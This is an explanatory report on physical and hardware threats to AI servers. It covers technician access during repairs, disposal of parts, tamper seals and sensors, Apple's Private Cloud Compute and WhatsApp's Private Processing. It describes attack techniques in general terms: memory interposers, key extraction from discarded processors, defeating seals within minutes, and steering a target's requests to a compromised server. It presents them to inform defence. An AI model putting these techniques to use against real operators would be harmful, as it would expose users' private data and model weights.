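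That comes to 3,650 repairs a year, or about three for every ten servers. Each repair can take several visits, because the technician has to come back if the first action fails. The visits are unlikely to be spread evenly across servers. On the cluster Lablup studied, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, though not every exclusion meant a hardware defect. A technician may therefore have an ordinary reason to keep returning to the same machine.

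Repairs to the processor's memory modules, the target of the interposer attacks, seem to be much rarer. In Meta's list of 678 interruptions, the GPUs' own memory caused 155 and system memory caused two. At the same proportion, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs with 29 interruptions a day would have a system memory failure about once every 12 days. Memory repairs are probably more frequent than that, because a module can produce errors without stopping a job.

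Even so, an operator could probably arrange for a second person to be present whenever a ticket calls for removing a memory module. That rule would not cover a technician who opened the server to change a network card and also removed the memory. Covering that case would require a second person at every repair that involves opening a case, or about ten a day across the fleet.

### Parts that leave the building

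After a swap, the technician has the old part. It may go back to its maker under warranty, or go to a repair vendor or disposal company. The data someone could still read from it depends on the part.

Drives are the most obvious risk, because they keep their contents without power. Google's storage software encrypts user data before it reaches the drive, which also protects the data from malicious drive firmware. ServeTheHome describes a separate room inside Google's data centers where staff destroy drives, so those drives never leave the site intact.

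Encrypting drives from the start matters most for those that fail, since it may be impossible to wipe them. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug at Meta that put solid-state drives into read-only mode. Such a drive can't be overwritten, but its data might still be readable. If the data was encrypted, destroying the key is enough. Otherwise, the safe course is to shred the drive.

Memory modules are less of a problem, because they lose their contents soon after the power goes off. A motherboard may keep firmware, network settings and perhaps passwords in its management controller, so it needs wiping too.

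Processors and GPUs hold no customer data once the power is off, but they do hold the secret keys used for attestation. Someone who obtained a discarded processor could install it in their own server and extract its key, as Chuang and colleagues did. This requires a working processor, and technicians sometimes remove healthy parts. Wen and colleagues list unnecessary hardware swaps among the consequences of poor diagnosis. An operator that gives customers a list of its processors should therefore remove each one from the list as soon as it leaves the building.

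Careless disposal of hardware has exposed data without any attack. In September 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that Morgan Stanley's wealth management business would pay $35 million for failing to protect the personal data of about 15 million customers. The firm had hired a moving and storage company to retire thousands of drives and servers, though the company had no experience in destroying data. The movers sold devices to a third party, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customer data still on them. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

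The same case shows the value of a chain of custody, a record of who held each device, where and when. While replacing servers in its branch offices, the firm checked its records and found 42 servers missing. The branch equipment could encrypt its data, but the firm had left encryption off for years.

### What guidance for AI developers asks

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, grades a developer's defenses on five levels by the attackers they are likely to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 3 covers criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A dishonest technician acting alone would be a level 3 threat, while one working for a foreign intelligence service could belong at level 4 or 5.

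The study treats physical access as a separate route of attack. Among other measures, it recommends keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people reach them, running a program against insider threats and using confidential computing. Limiting the number of copies is easiest for a model still in development. Once a company offers a model to the public, it may need copies on many servers. At the repair rate estimated above, 1,000 servers holding the weights would need about 290 repairs a year, and the repaired machines would soon hold the weights again.

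RAND's later guidance is less reliable on this point. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists Intel's and AMD's TEEs among the available commercial products, and repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital asset custody company, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access." Intel had said the opposite about its server processors in 2021. A developer who believed the claim might neglect the guards, locks and inspections that Intel's design depends on.

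### Owners and tenants

A company that owns its data center can compare the repair ticket with the door log, the case sensor and the server's records. In a colocation site, the landlord has the door log and camera footage, the tenant has the server's records, and a repair vendor may have the ticket. A mismatch will go unnoticed unless someone compares these records.

Google reduces this problem in third-party buildings by running its own security equipment and controlling its own network connections, which few tenants could afford to do. It applies the same infrastructure controls there as in its own data centers unless it states otherwise.

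Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, recommends cheaper measures for individual cabinets, such as locks that read cards or fingerprints, cameras, and software that flags access at unusual times. Its example is an employee of one colocation customer who opens another's cabinet to steal data. It warns that someone has to manage permissions for each cabinet, and that a faulty digital lock could delay an urgent repair.

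Some clusters involve several companies even without a landlord. Five organizations, including a telecom company, an AI developer and a storage supplier, shared monitoring of the cluster in Lablup's study. This helped them diagnose a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 servers worked together. But this kind of arrangement could also give several companies a reason to send someone to the same rack, and each would have its own hiring checks and records.

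A company that rents servers from a cloud provider is further removed from the repair. *Guard* (2026) describes software that tries increasingly drastic ways to revive a faulty server and replaces it if they all fail. A renter replaces a server by handing it back and receiving another, usually without its repair history. The renter can test how well the replacement performs, but can rarely tell whether anyone has opened it.

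## Seals, tamper switches and enclosures that erase keys

A server's owner wants to know whether anyone has opened the case and, ideally, to make opening it pointless. Protection against tampering comes in three kinds. A tamper-evident object shows that someone has been inside, as a broken foil seal does on a medicine bottle. A tamper-resistant object, such as a safe, is hard to get into. A tamper-responsive object reacts to a break-in, usually by destroying what the intruder wanted, like a cash box that stains its banknotes when forced open.

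### Four levels of protection for keys

The US government's FIPS 140-3 standard uses seals, tamper switches and enclosures that erase keys. It sets four security levels for cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that hold secret keys and encrypt data with them. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for companies that build products around one of its chips, summarizes the physical requirements.

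| Level | What the device needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Tamper-evident construction that also hides the inner workings from view |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys when someone tampers with a cover or door; any seals carry unique identifiers |
| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure, plus protection against extreme conditions and deliberately induced faults |

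The difference between Levels 3 and 4 matters most when an intruder drills into the device. A Level 3 device has to react only at its covers and doors, so an intruder who drills through a side wall may meet only strong material, while a Level 4 device has to react wherever the intruder breaks in.

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the US standard used to certify these modules, states that conformance is not enough to ensure that a module is secure. It makes the operator responsible for judging whether the protection suits the data. The goal is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. The weights of a leading AI model could be valuable enough to justify a very expensive attack.

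### A card that destroys its own keys

IBM's 4770 is a hardware security module on a card that plugs into a server. NIST's *Certificate #4558* rates it at Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. IBM (2023) describes a tamper-detecting envelope around the card's electronics. If anything penetrates it, the hardware erases the card's secrets in under a millisecond, without involving the main software. The card needs those secrets to start, so it never works again.

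Temperatures below about −38°C or above 90°C have the same effect, and so does a dead battery. These conditions could otherwise help an attacker, since memory chips hold their contents longer when cold, and the sensors need power. The card reacts less drastically to smaller departures from normal. Above 83°C, for example, it keeps its keys but stops until it cools down.

The design depends on nobody needing to open the card. IBM provides no maintenance role (the standard's term for someone authorized to service a module) and asks owners only to replace the battery before it runs down.

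The card also has very little data to protect. Application keys leave it only in encrypted form, so the host can store them. An AI developer could keep the key to its encrypted weights on such a card, but would have to release that key, or the decrypted weights, to a server to run the model. The card would not protect the copy in the server's memory.

The 4770's certificate was due to expire on September 21, 2026. All FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to historical status that day, according to *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*, an announcement from Utimaco, a rival manufacturer. This affects what US agencies should buy, but not how the card's sensors work.

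### Every seal failed

Tamper evidence is usually much simpler than this, often just a numbered sticker, strap or wire across an opening. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, explains that a seal is meant only to record that someone got in, not to keep people out as a lock does. Johnston's team at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, spent years testing how well seals do this.

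Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, reported on 198 seals that their team had not previously assessed. The seals ranged from cheap and simple to expensive and electronic, and many were in use for critical purposes. They devised 289 attacks, at least one for each seal, and defeated every seal quickly using low-tech methods available to almost anyone. Price was a poor guide to how hard a seal was to defeat, and the high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones.

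Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the team's attacks took from three seconds to two hours, with an average of four minutes, which would fit easily into a server repair. In most attacks, the attacker opened the seal, closed it again and repaired the damage, so the seal would look intact to a later inspector.

These were specialists who could study each seal in advance, and a first-time intruder would probably be slower. But a dishonest technician would also have time to practice, since anyone can buy the same seals. The tests are more than 20 years old, and newer seals may be better. Johnston and colleagues found that simple changes to a seal, or to the way people used it, could make it much more effective, but that users almost never made these changes. According to *It's in the way that you use it*, an article in the trade magazine DC Velocity, the team also concluded that the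 type of seal matters less than how people use it.

### What inspectors did with the seals

New Jersey's voting machines are an example of seals used poorly. The state relied on seals to stop anyone from replacing the chips that count votes, and citizens challenged the machines in court. *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011) describes the seals that the state used or proposed during the case. Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, was not a neutral observer because he was an expert witness against the state, but he demonstrated his results to the judge.

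Each time the plaintiffs' experts defeated a set of seals, the state proposed another. Appel removed and replaced the whole third set in the courtroom in under 45 minutes. The judge wrote that most of the seals looked unaltered and a few showed minimal damage. She was given two padlock-style seals, one of which he had tampered with, and said she couldn't see any difference.

He lists eight conditions for a seal to work and says it is likely to fail if any one is missing. Most concern the people around the seal, and servers raise the same problems.

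| Condition | What Appel found in New Jersey | The same problem with a server |
|---|---|---|
| The seal is in place whenever an attacker has access | Workers opened the machines legitimately to change batteries | A technician removes the seal to do the repair |
| Nobody can get in without disturbing it | One strap was so flexible that the cover came off with the seal still on | Ports and drive bays may be outside the sealed lid |
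| Nobody can take it off and put it back unnoticed | He did this repeatedly with ordinary tools | The technician may have hours alone with the machine |
| Nobody can fit a matching replacement | Many makers sell seals with whatever numbers the buyer wants | A technician could order duplicates |
| Someone keeps protected records of each seal's number | Officials could not describe any such records in court | The technician must not be able to edit the record |
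| Someone inspects the seal and checks its number | Half of 50 sampled forms had no seal number | Someone has to check before every repair |
| Inspectors have training | Poll workers had two hours of training, none of it about seals | Staff must know what tampering looks like on that type of seal |
| Someone acts on a discrepancy | No county clerk refused to certify a result over missing numbers | Someone has to take a working server out of service over a scratched label |

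The state's fourth proposal used more seals, with six kinds in nine places. Johnston testified that he had never seen more than three on one system, even in nuclear safeguards, and that a large number reduces security because inspectors can't concentrate on any of them for long. One of the new adhesive seals was so hard to handle that a state official ruined nine before he managed to apply one. The one he applied had gaps that an inspector could have mistaken for tampering.

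Seals also protect only the openings they cover. None of the seals the state had proposed for the same model of voting machine covered its front panel, and Argonne's team altered that panel so that a radio signal could make one candidate's button count for another. Someone could also cut the seals without touching the machine, just to cast doubt on an election. In a data center, cutting seals could put healthy servers out of service until staff had inspected them.

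Appel thinks seals can work on a container designed for sealing, over a limited time, against people with limited access, in an organization with good reason to report anomalies. A new server traveling from the factory to a data center comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It meets few of them once it is in a rack, because it may stay there for years and technicians have to open it for repairs.

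### Sensors and markings for a whole server

The cheapest sensor for a server is a lid switch, an electrical contact that changes state when someone lifts the cover. Google combines such signals with its other alerts, and Apple fits a tamper switch to its Private Cloud Compute servers. A switch can report an opening immediately, whereas a seal reveals one only when someone inspects it. However, a switch covers only the panel it is attached to and doesn't show what the person did inside. Technicians normally unplug a server before opening it, so the switch also needs a battery or some other way to record that the lid came off.

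Glitter varnish painted across a screw or seam leaves a random pattern of hundreds of flakes. Copying their positions would be much harder than changing a serial number, which Appel found fairly easy. The owner can photograph the pattern and have software compare it with a new photograph before the next repair, so the inspector doesn't need a trained eye. But each repair destroys the pattern, and someone has to make and photograph a new one. If that person is the technician who did the repair, later comparisons won't reveal anything the technician left inside.

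A conductive mesh is a dense pattern of fine wires or printed tracks wrapped around the protected parts. A circuit monitors the mesh's electrical properties, which change if a drill or probe breaks a track or joins two together. Combined with a battery and a circuit that erases keys, a mesh can make a small device tamper-responsive on every side.

Radio sensing can detect tampering without a wrapping around the hardware. A transmitter inside the case sends a signal that reflects off the metal parts to a receiver. Adding or moving a piece of metal changes the received signal, which the system compares with an earlier measurement. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) tested this on a rack server and detected thin metal needles pushed into the case. In principle, the same method could detect an interposer under a memory module. But a legitimate repair would also change the signal, because a new part never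 sits exactly where the old one did. The operator would then have to take a new reference measurement, which would include any device the technician had planted.

### Why AI servers are hard to enclose

IBM's card is small and stays closed for life. A server with eight GPUs can give off around ten kilowatts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out of the case. Vents wide enough for the air also let in a probe, and coolant pipes, power leads and network cables need openings too. FIPS 140-3 requires a Level 3 enclosure to resist probing through its openings. Designers can do this by bending the air's path, but this makes cooling harder.

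An enclosure around an AI server would also need an authorized way to turn off its tamper response for repairs, since a fleet of 12,500 servers may need about ten a day. A dishonest technician could use the same procedure to fit an interposer and then turn the protection back on, so the enclosure would protect the interposer too.

False alarms would be expensive if each one permanently disabled a server, as a break-in does to IBM's card. Even if each enclosure gave a false alarm only once in 100 years on average, a fleet of 12,500 servers would have 125 a year, or about one every three days, and the operator would lose 1,000 GPUs a year. An alarm that only wiped the server's memory and disk keys would require a restart and an inspection, which an operator could probably manage.

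That milder reaction protects the prompts and weights on the server when someone opens it. It can't erase the identity keys that chip makers build permanently into processors and GPUs, so an operator should also stop trusting the machine's attestation until someone has inspected it.

A smaller enclosure covering only the processor and its memory modules, where the interposers go, might be more practical. Faults in system memory rarely interrupt Meta's training jobs, so this cover could stay closed during most repairs while technicians worked on the GPUs and network cards around it. Openings would then be rare enough to justify a second person and a careful inspection. Designers would still have to remove the processor's heat, but they would have far fewer cables to deal with.

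### AMD's second piece of silicon

AMD has instead put its protection inside the chip package of Versal TR, announced on November 12, 2026. Versal chips combine ordinary processors with circuits that the customer can reconfigure, and this version adds protective silicon on the back. AMD protects the back because, as TechRadar explains, most high-performance chips sit face down in their packages, with the bare silicon facing up. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, and an attacker who thins that layer can watch the transistors switch or use a laser to cause errors. The metal shields on many secure chips are on the front.

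CEA-Leti, a French research institute, presented a shield for the backs of chips as early as 2017. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote in 2024 that defenses that detect such attacks are highly effective but expensive and highly customized. If AMD's product works, it would make such a defense available as a standard part. Sugue (2026) reports in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* that many organizations now combine enclosures, specialized chips and other measures of their own, which adds cost and complexity. An ordinary version of each Versal TR chip is already available and fits the same place on a circuit board, so engineers can develop on that version and switch later.

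AMD also advertises a "cryptographic binding" between the two pieces of silicon but doesn't explain it. TechRadar takes it to mean that each shield works only with its own chip, so an attacker couldn't fit a substitute. The new chips have better detectors for sudden changes in supply voltage, including changes on two power lines at once. In 2021, researchers at TU Berlin used voltage changes to extract keys from the security processor in AMD's EPYC server chips.

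These chips, which AMD calls tamper-resistant, are also partly tamper-responsive because they refuse to start after tampering. IBM's card goes further and destroys its keys. A chip that only refuses to start may still contain secrets that a well-equipped laboratory could look for.

AMD promises protection only against specified physical attacks. It says the threat model and limitations are in the product documentation, but the public product page doesn't link to it, so outsiders can't yet tell which attacks AMD has left out. Independent tests have to wait for samples, which are due in the second half of 2027. PurePC's *AMD Versal TR to adaptacyjne układy SoC z dodatkową strukturą krzemową* (2026) reports that production will start in 2028. The announcement does not change the threat model for EPYC processors, so in an AI server this protection would cover only a Versal TR chip, perhaps on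 a network card.

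## Apple's sealed and audited servers for Private Cloud Compute

Apple seals new Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers for the trip from the factory to the data center, when a seal is most useful. PCC handles AI requests that are too demanding for the model on a user's iPhone or Mac. Apple designs the chips, servers and operating system and runs the service, so it can inspect each server before anyone's data reaches it.

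Apple also plans for the possibility that its server inspections fail. Its threat model includes an attacker with physical access to a server and enough skill to extract the data being processed, while Intel and AMD exclude physical attackers from theirs.

### From the factory to a certificate

Before a server leaves the factory, Apple records its components and takes high-resolution images of them. Staff then seal the case and activate a tamper switch. A factory in Houston had begun shipping some of these servers to Apple's data centers by October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple's Houston-built AI servers now shipping*. When a server arrives, several Apple teams validate it again by cross-checking data from independent sources while an outside observer monitors the process.

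Suppose a worker at a shipping company opens a server and fits a small circuit board inside. The tamper switch should register the opening. If the worker defeats the switch and replaces the seal, a new image of the interior would still show a part that is not in the factory image. A worker who swaps a component instead would have to match the inventory. The attack is difficult because the worker must fool all these checks together, and the shipping company presumably cannot edit the records they rely on.

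But the comparison cannot reveal changes made before Apple took the first image, such as a supplier altering a chip before assembly.

A server that passes goes on to a signing ceremony, a scripted procedure in which several people jointly use a very sensitive key. Apple described this stage to an independent auditor. The key belongs to the Apple certificate authority that certifies PCC servers, and it stays offline in hardware security modules. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part.

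One ceremony can cover thousands of servers, so a software toolkit automates most of it. The participants first confirm that they have an approved version of the toolkit, which then runs five checks on each server. A server that fails any check gets no certificate. The toolkit measures the software running on each server and compares it with a public log of approved releases. Apple also requires that the chip is genuine and untampered, that the server's configuration meets Apple's published policies, and that a chain of custody covers the hardware for its whole life. The ceremony also includes a search for certificates that the signing hardware issued at any other time.

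| Step | What it would catch | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | A missing or substituted part | A doctored part with the right identity |
| High-resolution imaging | An added board or chip | A change inside a chip, or one made before the first image |
| Seal and tamper switch | Someone opening the case in transit | An attacker who defeats both |
| Revalidation on arrival | Differences from the factory record | A factory record that was already false |
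| Toolkit checks | The wrong chip, configuration or software | An added device that affects none of these |
| Three teams and an outside observer | One employee certifying a bad server | Teams acting together, or on orders |
| Search for extra certificates | Secret use of the signing key | False records in the signing hardware |

The certificate covers keys that derive from a unique secret in the server's Secure Enclave, a security processor inside the Apple chip. A user's device will not send data to a server if it cannot validate the server's certificate.

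This prevents the cheapest version of the TEE.fail attack, in which the attacker takes the key from their own server. Extracting the keys from an ordinary Mac would gain the attacker nothing, because those keys never went through a ceremony. The attacker would need a certified server, and could then impersonate only that server. Apple says that nobody can copy or extract the request decryption keys from the Secure Enclave.

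The arrangement still depends on trusting Apple. *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's first announcement by the security company Trail of Bits, praised the design but noted that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what attestation can guarantee to users. The ceremony only partly solves this problem. A quorum of three teams can stop a rogue employee, but it protects users much less if Apple itself decides to certify an altered server or a government orders it to, because all three teams work for Apple.

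### What the auditor examined

Apple commissioned the audit and publishes the results as SOC 3 reports, the public version of a standard examination of a service company's controls. It issues a report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. In the report dated June 25, 2026, which covers May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026, the auditor concluded that Apple's controls over PCC provisioning were effective throughout the period and gave reasonable assurance that Apple met its commitments.

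The auditor's conclusion covers how Apple checks, certifies and keeps track of its servers. The auditor gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or on its wider cybersecurity program.

For physical access, the audit's most important exclusion is building security. Some PCC servers are in colocation sites, and Apple relies on three outside companies for physical security. The auditor did not examine those companies' controls, although Apple's own controls work only if theirs do. The auditor's report on the year to July 2025 also excludes them.

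Apple sets out what it expects of the three companies. An authorized person approves each individual's access, and staff review the access list every quarter. When someone leaves, the company removes their access within 24 hours of deactivating their record. Electronic locks control the entrances to server areas, and cameras record the entrances and keep the images for 90 days. Apple checks compliance by reading the companies' own audit reports once a year.

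These are ordinary requirements, and auditors often exclude suppliers that commission their own audits. But they offer little protection against a patient technician. If Apple opened and inspected each server once a year, and an intruder could have planted a device on any day of that year, the footage from the day it was planted would be gone about three times in four. The expected controls also cover only entry to the server area, so they would show that a technician went in but not which case the technician opened.

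The auditor also warned that such controls may fail against persistent attackers with advanced technical means, or because of design flaws in components. Apple's threat model includes attackers of this kind. Ordinary iPhone owners can read the report but may not rely on it, because the auditor wrote it for Apple, members of its security research program and its business customers.

### Keeping an attacker from choosing the victim

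Apple's second line of defense, which it calls target diffusion, is designed for the case where an attacker has broken into a server and can read what it processes. It is meant to prevent the attacker from steering the requests of one particular person, such as a journalist or a minister, to that server.

Apple first has to confirm that a request comes from a legitimate device without learning which one. It uses blind signatures, which let it sign a token without seeing it. The device disguises the token with a random number, Apple signs the disguised version, and the device removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original token.

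As an example with small numbers, suppose Apple's public numbers are 33 and 3, its secret number is 7, and every result is the remainder after division by 33. The device needs a signature on the token 5 and picks 2 as its random number.

| Step | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| The device disguises the token | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 |
| Apple signs the disguised token | 7⁷ = 823,543 | 28 |
| The device removes the disguise | 28 ÷ 2 = 14 | 14 |
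| Anyone checks the signature | 14³ = 2,744 | 5 |

Apple sees 7 and 28 when it signs, and 5 and 14 when the device uses the token. A different random number would connect 7 and 28 to a different token, so Apple cannot tell from its records which device the token 5 came from. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

The device's network address could still identify the user, so requests pass through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the address but cannot read the request, while Apple receives the request without the address. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an online essay, names Fastly and Cloudflare as the relay operators. It points out that if they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and route that user's requests to a compromised server.

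The device encrypts each request so that only some of the servers can decrypt it. A load balancer, which spreads work across the data center, sends the device a list of servers that are likely to be free, and the device checks their certificates and software before encrypting the request for them. The load balancer cannot identify the user's device, so it cannot pick a special list for a particular person.

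To illustrate how the odds behave, suppose PCC has 10,000 servers, one of them is broken, each list contains 40 servers, and a user sends 20 requests a day.

| Period | Chance that the broken server handles at least one request | Chance that it is on at least one list |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| One day | 0.2% | 8% |
| 30 days | 6% | 91% |

The middle column applies to an attacker who controls only the server. This attacker would receive one of the user's requests every 500 days on average. The right-hand column applies to someone who can also capture requests inside the data center and redirect them to the broken server. That person could probably open one of the user's requests within a month, but would have to find it first. If the whole service handled 100 million requests a day, the broken server could open 400,000 of them daily, and fewer than one in a million would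 be the user's.

A prompt may reveal who sent it. Apple can strip identifying details from the metadata, but Trail of Bits observed that there is virtually no way to filter them out of the text a user sends to the model. For example, an email that someone wants summarized usually contains names. An attacker who compromised a server could search everything it decrypted for one name, so capturing a chosen person's data would depend on chance and on how much data the server handled.

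Breaking into more servers improves the attacker's odds. If 100 of the 10,000 were compromised, about a third of the lists would include at least one of them. With lists of 100 servers instead of 40, the figure would be 63%, so Apple has a reason to keep the lists short. The attacker would also have to carry out all 100 break-ins unnoticed, which Apple's inspections are meant to make prohibitively expensive.

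Some requests involve more than one server, which increases the exposure from a compromised one. If each request ran on four servers instead of one, the compromised server would handle four times as many requests. The contents list of Apple's PCC Security Guide, as tracked by ConductAtlas, now includes a mechanism for one server to check another on behalf of a user's device. It also includes an agent that holds a conversation over a persistent connection and keeps limited information between requests. A compromised server handling such a conversation would reveal more than one handling a single summary.

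An attacker who also controlled the load balancer might put the compromised server on every list. Apple says the selection of servers can be audited statistically. In the example above, an uncompromised load balancer would put each server on 0.4% of the lists, so a server that appeared on all of them would stand out.

Trail of Bits replied that an adversary with this much control should be able to fake the statistics, unless the auditing happens at the network level. This objection is weaker if researchers do the counting, because someone inside the data center could edit Apple's logs but not lists that researchers had collected from many users' devices. Small biases would be hard to spot in either case. If researchers collected 1,000 lists, an honest server would appear on about four of them. A server that appeared twice as often would be on about eight, but roughly 500 of the 10,000 servers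 would appear on at least eight by chance. However, a bias that small would only double the attacker's share of requests.

### Tokens that link requests

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software that sends requests from Macs and iPhones and found a gap in the anonymous credentials. A device exchanges a single long-lived token for batches of one-time tokens, then attaches one of these to each request.

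Apple's one-time tokens contain a fingerprint calculated from the long-lived token and an added value called a salt, whereas those in an ordinary scheme of this type contain random numbers. The server that processes a request receives the fingerprint, the long-lived token and the salt, so it can work out which requests came from the same long-lived token.

A server that saw the same long-lived token in several requests could link them, but it would not learn the user's name, because blind signing hides who received the token. If one prompt identified its author, however, the link would identify the author of the others too. A single compromised server would rarely benefit, since it would seldom receive two requests from the same person. An attacker who controlled many servers or the load balancer would benefit much more.

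The link exists so that servers can check that a one-time token belongs with the long-lived token beside it. In the researchers' tests, the servers accepted pairs of tokens from different devices. They also accepted a long-lived token after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros, although Apple's published source code contains a check for this. A one-time token worked between two and five times. These lapses mostly weaken Apple's defenses against abuse of a free service, and an outsider still needs a valid one-time token to send anything. But the link reduces users' privacy for the sake of a check that the servers did not appear to perform.

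Apple acknowledged the findings and thanked the researchers. According to Dittmar and colleagues, the company clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

### Memory without a slot

The memory attacks of 2024 to 2026 relied on removable modules. In Apple's Mac chips, the memory sits in the same package as the processor, and PCC servers presumably follow the same design. That design leaves no slot for an interposer and no module whose size record a technician could falsify. Tapping the memory would require laboratory work on the chip package itself, which would be very hard to pass off as a routine repair.

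The servers Apple builds have this advantage, but it does not extend to Google Cloud, where Apple began running part of PCC in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*.

The chip package makes memory harder to reach but does not encrypt it. The Secure Enclave encrypts its own small area of memory and detects when old data has been put back there, which gives Apple's most sensitive keys the kind of protection that Intel dropped from its servers. Prompts and model weights are in main memory, and much less is public about how Apple protects it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* found little public detail on how Apple brought confidential computing to its chips. Signed startup at least stops an attacker from restarting the server into software that copies whatever is left in memory.

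### When a sealed server breaks

Sealed servers still fail, and a repair breaks the seal. The effect on the server's certificate depends on which part needs replacing.

Neither the memory nor the processor is a replaceable module, so if either failed, Apple would have to replace the whole chip package and probably the board. The new chip would have a different Secure Enclave and therefore a new identity. Users' devices would refuse to send it data until it had gone through a ceremony, so the certificate system makes a full inspection necessary after this kind of repair.

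A failed fan, power supply or network part is more troublesome because the technician opens the case to replace it, but the chip keeps its identity. Its certificate would remain valid unless Apple canceled it. If the tamper switch makes an opened server unusable until it passes a new ceremony, a repair is no easier to exploit than delivery. If the switch only sends an alert, someone has to decide whether the alert matches an approved repair, which is the problem Google faces with its case sensors.

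Apple's 2024 post mentions the switch but does not describe its effect, and the audit report does not mention repairs. Apple requires a chain of custody over the whole life of the hardware, which should cover repairs. The strictest policy would be to treat every opened server as a new one. Apple could also retire servers that fail, which would lose some computing capacity but leave technicians no reason to open a server in service.

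The factory images would help Apple check a server after a repair. Apple can compare the server with an image taken before any technician had access to it, and the only difference should be the replaced part.

A technician diagnosing a fault also has less access to a PCC server than to most servers. Before the server handles user data, it enters a restricted mode that blocks debugging and administrative commands. Diagnostic tools presumably run before that point, when the server has no user data.

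### What outsiders can check

In October 2024, Apple opened much of the software to inspection. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced source code for some key components and a virtual research environment, which runs PCC's server software, with minor modifications, on a Mac. Apple also offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws.

The program has uncovered at least one important flaw. Cyber Security News reported that a researcher at Sentry Security found it in darwin-init, the first ordinary program to run when a PCC server starts. An attacker could have written files with full administrator rights during startup and redirected telemetry about AI requests to an outside server. The researcher received $150,000, matching the maximum Apple had set for exposing user data from a privileged network position. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-20685*,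 also describes an attacker in such a position and lists Apple's fix in a later release.

A technician who handles network equipment might be able to reach that position. The lack of a shell did not prevent the attack, and a seal would not have prevented it either, because the attacker did not need to open the case.

Apple may wait up to 90 days after logging a release before it publishes the software, so a bad release could run for three months before outsiders could examine it. Dittmar and colleagues add that Apple has published only part of the source code, and that nobody can compile it and get the same program that Apple ships. Researchers have to work backward from the finished program, without labels to help them read it. For example, anyone who read only the source code would have believed that the servers performed the signature check they actually skipped.

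Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, raise the broader objection that attestation identifies a program without proving how it behaves. They studied Apple Reference Image, a system for proving that a photograph is genuine, which uses PCC servers to process the raw image. They built a small model of the service with two approved programs. Both passed the same checks and returned identical pictures for 27 photographs, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which they could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly.

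The experiment does not show that Apple keeps any data, as Husain and Nguyen acknowledge. It also leaves out Apple's main safeguard, which is that researchers can examine its real releases and might notice code that stores extra data. The test client checked only that each program was on the approved list. The safeguard depends on someone looking closely at each release, and Husain and Nguyen recommend technical limits on what a program can store or send out, along with independent checks on its permissions.

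Outsiders can check the hardware far less than the software. The research environment simulates the Secure Enclave and has no case, tamper switch or memory chips to attack. TEE.fail and DDRop used hardware that anyone can buy, but Apple does not sell its PCC servers. This also makes it harder for criminals to practice. But an intelligence agency that intercepted a shipment could study a real server, which public researchers cannot do, so the lack of published attacks on this hardware is weak evidence that none would work.

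## WhatsApp's Private Processing: attestation tested against insiders with physical access

Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarize unread messages or suggest wording, and Meta promises that this won't expose their encrypted messages to the company. Unlike Apple, which avoids removable memory by designing its own chips, Meta runs the service on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so its servers have the memory slots that interposers fit into.

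Meta's threat model covers insiders with physical or remote access who interfere with a protected virtual machine while it starts or runs. It also covers anyone who presents a previously compromised server as uncompromised. AMD, which supplies the processors, excludes most physical attacks from its own threat model, so Meta is trying to defend against attacks that AMD does not promise to stop.

When Meta had the service audited in 2025, each request passed through several confidential virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. An orchestrator received the messages, a second machine ran the model that wrote the summary, and a third checked the result against Meta's standards. The last two also used an NVIDIA H100 GPU in protected mode.

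Nobody can open an SSH or console session in these virtual machines. Operators diagnose faults through a small program inside each one that answers a limited set of requests. Their hosts accept SSH logins, which Meta monitors, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated in October 2026). The published interposer attacks needed control of the host's software, which some Meta insiders may already have.

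### What the phone checks before sending a message

The phone opens the connection by sending a random number. The orchestrator's virtual machine creates a new key pair for that connection, and AMD's security processor signs a report that ties the keys to the random number. The phone then runs several checks.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| AMD's signature leads back to a root key built into the app | A machine with no genuine AMD processor |
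| The random number and the connection's public key match the report | A recorded report from an earlier connection |
| Firmware versions and settings meet minimums built into the app | Firmware with known flaws, or a virtual machine in debug mode |
| Cloudflare has signed the software's fingerprint | Software missing from the public log |
| The log entry has not expired, and Meta has not revoked it | Old software with known flaws |

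If a check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending the messages. The orchestrator checks the other virtual machines in the same way.

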